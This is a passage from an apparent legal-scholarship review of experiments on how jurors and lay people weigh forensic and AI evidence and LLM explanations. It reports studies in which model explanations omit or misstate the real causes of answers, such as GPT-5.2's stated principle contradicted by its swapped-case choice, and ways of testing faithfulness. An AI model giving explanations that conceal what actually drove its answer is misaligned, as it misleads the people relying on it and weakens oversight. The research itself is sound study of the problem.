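The researchers then turned the fingerprint case into a video trial, with a transcript of about 7,500 words, for community members to deliberate on. The examiner's experience still increased the weight jurors gave the evidence, and technology still made no difference. This time, scientific testing made no difference either. The researchers think that jurors who cannot judge a method judge the person using it instead. They consider this a mistake because research finds that experience and credentials are poor predictors of an expert's accuracy.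 The experiments cannot show whether training, casework or court appearances mattered most, because the researchers made the experienced examiner more impressive in several ways at once.

These results count against the idea that advanced equipment overly impresses jurors. They are less informative about how jurors treat a machine's conclusion, because a human examiner interpreted the prints and testified in every version. If jurors judge evidence mainly by the witness who presents it, they may not know how to weigh machine output presented without a witness, a situation that proposed Rule 707 addresses.

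Nicholas Schweitzer, who co-wrote the article, led a project on forensic testimony funded by the US National Institute of Justice. Luther reports in an industry blog post, *Demystifying the Thoughts of a Juror during Expert Testimony*, that 876 people in Phoenix watched one of 32 videos in groups of six to eight and deliberated to a unanimous verdict. That is about four juries per video, too few to reveal a modest effect on verdicts.

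Schweitzer's *Communicating Forensic Science* (2015) reports that jurors relied heavily on the expert's experience and stated certainty, and were apparently insensitive to evidence about whether the technique was valid. In Luther's account, jurors convicted three times as often when the expert said the trace definitely came from the defendant as when the expert said only that it was consistent with him. The expert's wording therefore had far more effect than the equipment.

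*Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) reports more complicated results from the project's three experiments. The examiner's experience gave the evidence more weight but apparently did not change the verdict. Evidence in the defendant's favour had little influence at first, but after deliberation it mattered as much as the examiner's experience. When an expert conceded that the analysis might contain errors, jurors gave bitemark evidence less weight and fingerprint evidence more. Schweitzer attributes this to people already trusting fingerprints more than bitemarks. An expert who admits fallibility may seem honest to jurors who believe in the method and may confirm the suspicions of those who don't. The same might happen when an expert concedes that a program makes mistakes, but these experiments did not test evidence from a program.

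In the video trial that Koehler and his co-authors describe, deliberation changed the verdicts of nearly one in five jurors, almost always from guilty to not guilty. Experiments on machine evidence that collect only individual verdicts, as the bullet experiment did, may therefore overstate how often juries would convict.

### A judge and an AI that disagree

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, had a person and a machine contradict each other in two experiments, with 1,735 and 1,731 Japanese adults. Japanese lay judges help decide sentences, so participants chose a killer's sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

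Half the participants read that the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and the other half read the reverse. All of them read that the judge was a veteran, that the AI had learned from a large body of case law, and that both had the same information about the defendant. The researchers also varied the motive for the killing. In the first experiment, a woman strangled her husband either to escape his regular violence or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man killed his mother either because she was terminally ill and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house.

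Watamura and colleagues predicted that people would side with the judge where the circumstances called for sympathy, which they might think an AI lacks. They did not:

| | Average with mitigating circumstances | Average without them | Effect of swapping the recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing of a husband | 3.43 | 5.20 | none detected (p = .75) |
| Killing of a mother | 3.64 | 5.98 | none detected (p = .10) |

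The circumstances moved the average by about 2 points. Enough participants remained in the analysis to give a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 points or more from swapping the recommendations, so the judge's opinion probably did not count for much more than the AI's.

Watamura and colleagues infer that jurors may give AI opinions as much weight as judges' opinions. But participants would also give these answers if they ignored both recommendations and sentenced according to the story. The experiments had no group that read the story without any recommendation, and such a group would not have distinguished the two explanations, because opposite recommendations of equal weight would cancel out. To measure the influence of each, the researchers would have needed versions with only a judge's recommendation and versions with only an AI's.

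Many participants did not read carefully. Watamura and colleagues excluded everyone who missed any of three factual questions, such as whether the wife had used a knife, which left 787 people in the first experiment and 860 in the second. The experiments took place in December 2023, and people may think differently about AI now.

The earlier studies that Watamura and colleagues review often found a preference for humans. In one, people rated a human judge's decisions as procedurally fairer than a robot judge's. In another, people imagining their own divorce trusted a human judge more. However, 958 Dutch participants rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. Most of these studies asked people whom they trusted or which procedure was fair, but a juror who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may still be moved by its recommendation. Watamura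 and colleagues suspect that journals more readily publish studies that find distrust of AI than studies that find no difference.

### Wrong advice about guilt

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people accept a machine's mistakes. They had 150 people in Spain each judge three criminal cases with help from an invented AI system. Other people had already rated the witness statements in these cases as pointing to guilt or innocence. The system agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

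One group saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement before seeing the assessment. Everyone rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and only the rating that fitted the witnesses' accounts counted as correct.

In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment were correct, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. Yet few people accepted it outright. These are their choices when the wrong assessment was on the screen, with the middle row worked out from the other two:

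| | Saw the AI first (76 people) | Judged first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 15 (20%) | 10 (14%) |
| Chose "medium" | 35 (46%) | 32 (43%) |
| Agreed with the witnesses | 26 (34%) | 32 (43%) |

Most people who departed from the witnesses moved to "medium". Even in the group that judged first, the number of correct answers fell from 49 to 32 after the AI's assessment appeared, so committing to an answer beforehand gave little protection. In the first two cases, where the AI was right, 63% of those who saw its assessment first got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged without it.

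Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, using nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 28.2 on average, compared with 18.1 among those who had not. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 70.8 with the assessment and 79.8 without it. Correct assessments no longer helped by a statistically significant amount.

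Agudo and colleagues stress that the AI's errors make people's judgements worse, as they did in both experiments, but the size of the shift also matters. The averages imply that a wrong assessment had an effective likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. The system was right two times in three, so if its errors were unrelated to the witnesses' errors, the appropriate ratio was about 2 (67% divided by 33%). Participants therefore gave its wrong assessments roughly the weight its accuracy justified, though they were never told how accurate it was. They gave it less weight when it agreed with the witnesses, with ratios of about 1.2. These are rough figures from group averages, but they don't suggest that the AI overwhelmed participants' judgement.

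The two kinds of wrong advice would also have different consequences in a criminal trial. A juror who moves from 18% to 28% after a false accusation should still acquit, but one who moves from 80% to 71% after a false exoneration may begin to doubt a conviction they had been ready to support. Small shifts therefore help defendants more than they harm them, though a false accusation could still lead to a conviction if the case was already close to proof.

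People accept an algorithm's conclusions more readily in some cases than in others. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants relied on a risk algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Scurich and Krauss found a similar reaction to the Static-99, where people who wanted to confine a man accepted a high score and doubted a low one.

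Deference also seems greater at work than in the laboratory. Agudo and colleagues modelled their procedure on RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there depart from its assessment only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Agreement this high may reflect habit, time pressure or fear of blame for overruling the system, none of which affects jurors in the same way. Officials may also reach some of the same assessments independently, if most prisoners are plainly low risk.

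### Lie detectors, eyewitnesses and faces

People can also give a machine too little weight. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants acted as judges and decided whether statements about past events were true, with predictions from an invented AI lie detector. The researchers varied the system's accuracy and its confidence in each prediction. They expected people to follow an accurate system more often when it was more confident. The results only partly supported this, and people wrongly rejected confident predictions that a speaker was lying. Such reluctance would protect an innocent defendant if the lie detector were inaccurate, but it would also lead people to reject accurate evidence.

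AI assistance has improved lay judgement of eyewitnesses. People tend to believe a confident witness less if she says "I remember his eyes" than if she says "I remember him". Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony* describes an experiment with 1,010 participants in which AI predictions of a witness's accuracy could eliminate this bias. Kelso reports in *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?*, a predissertation at the University of Virginia, that the improvement depended on how useful people thought the AI was. Kelso, Dobolyi and colleagues (2025) found in *AI assistance improves people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect eyewitness lineup identifications* that AI assistance also helped people tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

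There is little direct evidence on how jurors weigh facial recognition matches. The student poster *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making* (Sanford, 2025) describes a planned experiment in which students would read a trial transcript and give a verdict. The main evidence would be an eyewitness, a facial recognition match or other physical evidence, so the study would compare a machine's identification with a person's. The abstract reports no results.

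Surveys are a weaker substitute for experiments. Biometric Update's *Different responses worldwide to facial recognition in criminal justice report suggests* describes a survey in which Americans were more willing than other respondents to accept facial recognition in court as grounds for conviction without other evidence. Many respondents, especially in the United Kingdom, doubted that the technology was accurate. The survey asked about a hypothetical policy, and people who endorse it may still hesitate to convict a particular defendant on a match alone.

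### Experts who disclose that they used AI

*Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), a student project at the University of Lynchburg, tested how people react when an expert says on the witness stand that they used AI to prepare their opinion. Participants read about a psychopathic defendant and an expert who presented either brain images or a purely verbal description. Their confidence in the expert fell significantly after they learned the expert had used AI.

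The published abstract does not report the number of participants, the size of the fall, or whether the disclosure changed anyone's verdict. The participants apparently rated the same expert before and after the disclosure, so they may have guessed that they were meant to change their answer, like the people who estimated a man's risk before and after reading his Static-99R report. To separate the effect of AI from that of any late disclosure, the experiment would have needed a group that learned something else, for example that the expert had used ordinary statistical software.

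If the result holds up, it contrasts with the bullet experiment, in which the examiner lost little or no credibility by using an algorithm. That examiner described the algorithm from the start, it confirmed a comparison the examiner had already made by eye, and a developer explained how it worked. In the student project, participants learned about the AI after they had formed a view of the expert, and they may have felt that the expert had hidden something or had not done the work. A lawyer who expects the other side to reveal her expert's use of AI might do better to raise it first.

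### Why jurors can look more deferential than they are

Runyon's claim that jurors treat AI outputs as factual fits poorly with an experiment in which five out of six people did not accept a wrong assessment. Lawyers may still be accurately describing what they see. Public defenders interviewed for *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) felt that jurors were reluctant to question DNA evidence, including results from software. But a lawyer who watches a jury accept a program's result cannot see how that jury would have treated the same result from a person.

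In the bullet experiment, nearly nine in ten participants thought the examiner's comparison was moderately or extremely reliable, and the proportion was about the same with the algorithm as without it. Someone who saw only the algorithm versions could easily have concluded that jurors are in awe of algorithms. If jurors readily trust forensic testimony of every kind, a warning only about AI would leave most of the problem in place.

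Jurors may defer more to a machine when they have little other evidence. Agudo and colleagues think more of their participants would have accepted the AI's wrong assessments if the witness statements had been more ambiguous. The participants in the bullet experiment also had a human examiner's opinion to rely on. A juror who hears that a program has matched a distorted voice on a recording, but cannot make out the voice herself, has nothing comparable. The participants in the eyewitness experiment were closer to her position because they had little besides the witness's own words to judge by, and the AI's predictions influenced them enough to remove a bias.

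## Experiments on AI-generated explanations

Most of those experiments gave people only a conclusion, such as a match or a rating of guilt. A language model can also explain its answer in fluent prose, and a party may want jurors to hear the explanation. Computer scientists have tested how such explanations affect whether ordinary people accept an answer, using exam questions, puzzles and factual claims instead of criminal cases.

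### Three questions about one explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that assesses patients for heart disease. Suppose the model reports that a man has the disease and cites his age. Whether he is ill, whether his age affected the model's answer and whether the explanation would convince a reader are separate questions, as they were for the threatening letter and its misspelled word.

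Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also distinguishes explanations that people understand from those that help them decide correctly. Whether an explanation seems sensible also depends on the reader. Jurors are laypeople when it comes to most forensic evidence, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a doctor may see through an explanation whose technical terms impress a layperson.

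### Exam questions that few readers could solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not check the answer, so they recruited high school graduates. Each participant saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges, along with the language model DeepSeek R1's answer to each. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

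Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the text it generates before it answers, and another saw a summary of the trace. A fourth group read a justification of the answer written by a different model, DeepSeek V3. The last group read V3's arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
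|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications persuade people without informing them, and that both increase false trust, which they measure as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Their figures only partly support this. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who saw a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. Justifications raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest in a footnote that these people knew too little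 to tell right answers from wrong ones, which would mean that the explanations helped somewhat.

People who read the arguments for and against did best, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. But each percentage in the two acceptance columns is based on about 100 judgements, so a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance, and even the 15-point rise is uncertain.

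The helpfulness ratings are harder to dismiss. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The justifications scored highest, although DeepSeek V3 wrote them and DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers. The traces, the only texts R1 generated while reaching its answers, scored lowest. Traces are long and rambling, which may account for much of the difference. Still, more participants felt they understood how the answer was reached when they read a clear account by a model that had not produced it than when they read R1's trace.

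People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for people who did not, but they judged it correctly less often (55.8% against 66.7%). Participants rated the explanation after judging the answer, though, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

Participants also said how familiar each problem was. Those who said they could not solve a problem at all are probably the most like jurors facing forensic software. When they saw only the answer, they judged correctly 46.7% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Accuracy was 51.2% with a justification and 56.7% to 58.9% with the other kinds of explanation.

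### Persuasive and confident wording

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people used a short table of facts to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone in an old US census had a high income. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some people saw only the prediction, and the rest also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

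People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. If so, a judge who banned exaggerated language from AI explanations would remove the kind that influences people least.

The extra reliance did not make people more accurate, even though the system was usually right. People who saw only the prediction already followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, presumably because they could see when it did not fit the facts in the table. The explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Marusich and colleagues did not plan that analysis in advance, so it is less secure than the main result. The main result also agrees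 with a 2022 review of experiments with older kinds of explanation.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in the reasoning itself. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had started with sound reasoning and damaged some of it by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error:

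| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

People mostly noticed contradictions and invented content, which are visible on the page. They usually missed omissions, and a missing step hardly reduced their agreement. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in unaltered model reasoning. They are the easiest flaw for a party to defend in court because every remaining sentence can be true.

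Some participants read reasoning with words such as "definitely" and "clearly" added. They agreed with the verdict about as much as others did and trusted the model no more, but their odds of noticing an error were about 40% lower. In Schweitzer's mock trials, an expert's certainty made convictions far more common. Here, measuring only agreement or trust would have missed the effect of certainty.

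Park and colleagues also report that people who agreed with a verdict tended to trust the model and overlook errors. They interpret this as people judging the reasoning by whether they agreed with its conclusion. The correlation fits that account, but it would also appear if noticing an error led people to disagree with the verdict.

### When explanations helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in favour of explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, of which ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four wrongly. Some students saw only ChatGPT-5's answers. Others also saw its probabilities for the possible answers, explanations by human experts, or explanations by ChatGPT-5.

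| What students saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points compared with its answers alone, and they helped on both kinds of question. The students who read them were the only group to do better than the AI, which scored 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

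Each group had only 20 students, all from scientific or technical subjects. The article also prints the same test statistic for overall accuracy and error correction, probably by mistake, so the statistical support for one of them is unclear. Other research has been less encouraging. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bo and others in which help from a language model improved people's accuracy by 10%, but they still did slightly worse than the model alone.

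Explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students grids of shapes with one missing and asked them to choose the shape that completed the pattern. The students were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heat map of the picture. Their average confidence did not rise when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

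In a larger experiment with 100 students, those who read a written explanation of the AI's answer to a puzzle corrected 16.2% of its errors, while those who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5%. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that words explain an argument well but a pattern of shapes poorly. Another likely reason is that a reader can check an explanation of a logic question against the passage, which contains everything needed for the answer. An explanation of a wrong answer has to misread the passage or skip a step, which a careful reader could notice. Jurors can check some evidence in the same way. If an AI system summarises a contract or a set of text messages, they can read the originals. They cannot do this for a face match or a mixed DNA sample, where an explanation may cite features they have no means of assessing.

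### How researchers measure faithfulness

None of these experiments measured whether the explanations were faithful, and participants could not have known. Faithfulness depends on what the system would have done in a different case. If the man's age decided the diagnosis, the model should give a different answer for a younger man with the same symptoms. The explanation comes from one run on one patient and can read the same either way, so checking it requires changing the case and running the system again.

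One way to test an AI's explanation is to plant a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause. Mayne and colleagues argue that this test is becoming less useful because such hints rarely change newer models' answers, and without a change there is no omission to detect.

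Another method is to delete the words that the explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to distrust it. A model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, and models have continued to label a passage as positive or negative after researchers removed every word that expressed an opinion. Removing a single comma can change an answer, and so can running the same question again, so a change does not prove that the deleted words mattered.

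Mayne and colleagues therefore measure simulatability. They take a real record, such as one patient's, and have a model answer a question about it and explain the answer. Then they find another real record that differs in at most two details. A second model, the predictor, sees the original answer and guesses what the first model will say about the new record. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then compare both guesses with the model's actual answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

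score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%. An explanation that makes predictions worse has a negative score.

### Explanations that predict, and some that mislead

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with average scores between 11% and 37%. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models behave.

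Between 5.8% and 8.8% of the explanations by the leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, led all five predictors to the wrong answer, a failure the average does not show. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Someone who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to doubt it. Scores were lowest on dilemmas of this kind, averaging 6%.

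Such a failure can occur even when the explanation is accurate, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues calculated that, for one model, this randomness would limit even a perfect predictor to a score of 77.8%. The actual score was 35.6%, so randomness was not the main problem.

They also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and these helped almost as much. GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, and the gap was smaller for the other families of models. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the gap, which suggests that a model has some knowledge of itself that outsiders lack. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models have such knowledge. Whoever is right, explanations from a model with no access to how the answer arose gave about nine tenths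 of the benefit. Much of an explanation's predictive value may come from giving the reasons any competent model would use.

These tests also gave no one an incentive to hide a reason. One result may interest courts concerned about discrimination. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled predictors more often than usual if the two records differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age.

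### Do people learn to predict the model?

Mayne and colleagues used models as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also used 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Hong and Roth say that explanations consistently help people predict the model, but the gain among their human participants is small enough that it could be due to chance. Some of the extra confidence may come from seeing the same question twice. Even so, most participants ended up nearly certain of their predictions, more than a third of which were wrong.

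Participants also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, and hurt when a vivid but irrelevant detail drew people away from a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

Explanations helped the models that Hong and Roth tested as predictors far more than they helped people, with average improvements of about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. These figures are not strictly comparable with the human ones, because the models could also decline to guess. But on the questions that people answered, the models' predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The scores that Mayne and colleagues report may therefore overstate how much people would learn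 from the same explanations.

### Finding the sentence that mattered

A reasoning trace might seem more trustworthy than a justification, since the model generates it before the answer and uses it to reach the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell how the parts of a trace depend on each other. The researchers took traces from two models solving simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one.

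In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The model's reasoning includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters," and readers had to say which of four earlier sentences it depended on. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model would have written something else at that point. The more obvious choice, which restates the problem and mentions the 60 metres, was wrong.

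Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions, and 29% of their answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. No participant scored above 48%, and people who took longer did no better. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

The test may be stricter than it looks. Deleting a filler sentence can change what the model writes next without changing its final answer, and the models solved all these problems easily. A reader who wants to know why the model arrived at 540 metres may not need to know which remark led to which. Still, the result shows that people cannot reconstruct how a trace unfolded by reading it as they would a person's notes, so a lawyer who asks jurors to do this is probably asking too much.

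Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain how a reasoning trace can be useful to a model without faithfully describing its computation. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would write whatever you needed to continue, including private abbreviations, and leave out most of your thinking, so an onlooker could easily misread the board.

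They add an example with numbers. In the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, a rule produces each number from all the earlier ones. The written numbers are needed to calculate the next one, but they don't show the rule. A program could also add 10 to each number it writes down, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract the 10 whenever it reads them. It would still get the right result, but anyone who took the written numbers at face value would be wrong about every step. This example proves only that such a mismatch is possible. Measurements like those of Mayne and colleagues are needed to find out how often it happens in real traces.

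### What being convinced is worth

These results give a rough estimate of how much more a juror should trust an answer after finding its explanation convincing. The estimate again uses a likelihood ratio, here the rate at which people accept right answers divided by the rate at which they accept wrong ones. For the exam problems, the ratio was 1.1 with the answer alone, 1.3 with a justification and 1.4 with a trace or with arguments for and against. A juror who thinks a system is 80% likely to be right (odds of 4 to 1), and then finds its justification convincing, should raise that probability to about 84%.

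The ratio for the logic questions was at least 1.7 with ChatGPT-5's explanations, even if every student who failed to correct an error had accepted the AI's wrong answer. For written explanations of the visual puzzles, the same calculation gives a lower bound of at most 1.0. A ratio of 1.0 would mean that people kept wrong answers as readily as right ones.

Persuasiveness is therefore only weakly related to correctness, and the relationship is strongest where people can check the explanation against something in front of them. Persuasiveness appears to be even less related to faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasons produced the answer, though few experiments have measured both. People who read GPT-4's explanations became much more confident that they could predict the model but hardly better at predicting it. On the exam problems, the explanations that people found most helpful for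 understanding the AI's answer came from a different AI. A juror who cannot check an explanation has little reason to treat her conviction as evidence that the answer is right or that the stated reasons produced it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that people should evaluate an AI's explanation as an argument rather than as a report of what happened inside the system. This suits the logic questions, where people could judge the argument on its own merits. It is less helpful with a face match, because the only reason to believe the match is that the system produced it. Even a good argument adds very little support if it comes from someone who cannot see what the system responded to.

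### From exam questions to trials

The experiments used systems that were wrong far more often than a court would probably tolerate. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong on purpose, because rare errors are hard to study. People who read the justifications accepted 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. At those rates, 44% of the answers they accept are wrong if the system is right half the time, but only 4% are wrong if it is right 95% of the time. In both cases, a defendant whose case the system gets wrong faces a 58% chance that a given reader will accept the error.

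Participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues learned after every decision whether they had been right, but still relied too much on wrong predictions. Jurors see one case and get no such feedback, though they have more time, a reason to be careful, and eleven other people to argue with. In the research on reasoning traces, the most popular answers had low accuracy, which suggests that having more people won't help by itself. But those participants never spoke to each other, and a juror who notices a missing step can point it out to the rest.

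Jurors also have the rest of the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and asked them to either use the verdict or do more research. Participants could click to see two documents on which the system had based its verdict. They overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they also had an explanation. People who trusted the system less relied more on the documents.

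But participants used the documents less when they had an explanation, and returned to them when the explanation seemed weak. In court, an explanation could similarly distract jurors from a blurred photograph they can judge for themselves. How easily people can reach the evidence also matters. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people had to follow links to outside pages and opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. A jury that has a recording in the jury room can more easily check an AI's account of it than a jury that heard the recording once, a week earlier.

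In most of the experiments, too, nobody had chosen the explanation to suit a client or written it to mislead, and nobody challenged it. A challenge might matter a great deal. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) found that people tended to trust a model's answers whatever kind of explanation came with them. False explanations reduced that trust somewhat when participants could compare several responses side by side. A juror who hears only the explanation that one party chose to present has nothing to compare it with.

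## Experiments on partisan evidence and the safeguards of a trial

In a trial, the opposing lawyer can cross-examine an expert, call another expert, or ask the judge to limit the first expert's wording or tell the jury about errors. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named several of these measures when it left jurors to weigh weak but admissible evidence. Psychologists have tested these measures on mock jurors, mostly with fingerprint and firearm evidence. Computer scientists have tested something similar by having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a lay judge.

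Fewer convictions don't prove that a safeguard worked, because jurors should still believe sound evidence. An expert on false confessions, for example, may make jurors sensitive to the quality of a confession, so that they convict less often when the police used tactics known to produce false ones, or may just make them doubt every confession. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors’ Perceptions of Recanted Confessions* describes an experiment in which mock jurors who heard such an expert convicted less often whether or not the police had lied to the suspect about their evidence. Researchers have to vary the quality of the evidence as well as the safeguard to tell sensitivity from general scepticism, and few of the jury experiments did so.

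### Limits on an expert's wording

Firearms examiners traditionally testified that each gun leaves unique marks and that they could conclusively match a bullet to a gun. After scientists criticised this, the US Department of Justice and some judges required more cautious wording. *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) tested whether this wording affects jurors.

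In the first of two experiments, 1,420 people read a synopsis of a criminal case with one of seven versions of the examiner's conclusion. According to a summary of the same title by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, a "match" tripled the rate of guilty verdicts compared with an inconclusive result. Versions such as a match to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" raised the rate at least as much. Only the statement that the defendant's gun "cannot be excluded" had a smaller effect, doubling the rate.

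The mock jurors had reason to treat the first two phrases alike, since both mean that the gun fired the bullet. The weight of "cannot be excluded" depends on how many other guns could have fired it. The finding has a likelihood ratio of about 10 if the bullet's calibre and grooves would fit one gun in ten, but only 2 if they would fit half the guns in the city. Without knowing that proportion, nobody can tell whether a doubling of convictions is too much.

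Some judges let the examiner say only that the bullet is "consistent with" the gun. In *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025) report that this limit doesn't work. Their result conflicts with Schweitzer's mock trials, in which jurors convicted far less often after a "consistent with" conclusion than after a certain one. Schweitzer's jurors watched a video and deliberated, and the evidence was not a bullet, so several differences could explain the conflict. For now, judges can't count on a small change in the examiner's wording to change the verdict. CSAFE still recommends the cautious wording because it prevents overstatement and does no harm.

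### Cross-examination

In their second experiment, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier gave 1,260 people the synopsis, in which the examiner reported a conclusive match, "cannot be excluded" or an inconclusive result. Some participants also learned how a defence lawyer had cross-examined the examiner, but this made no detectable difference to their verdicts or their views of the testimony. With about 200 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point drop in one version, but not a large effect. Krauss and Sales had similarly found that clinical opinion still had more influence than actuarial evidence after adversary procedures.

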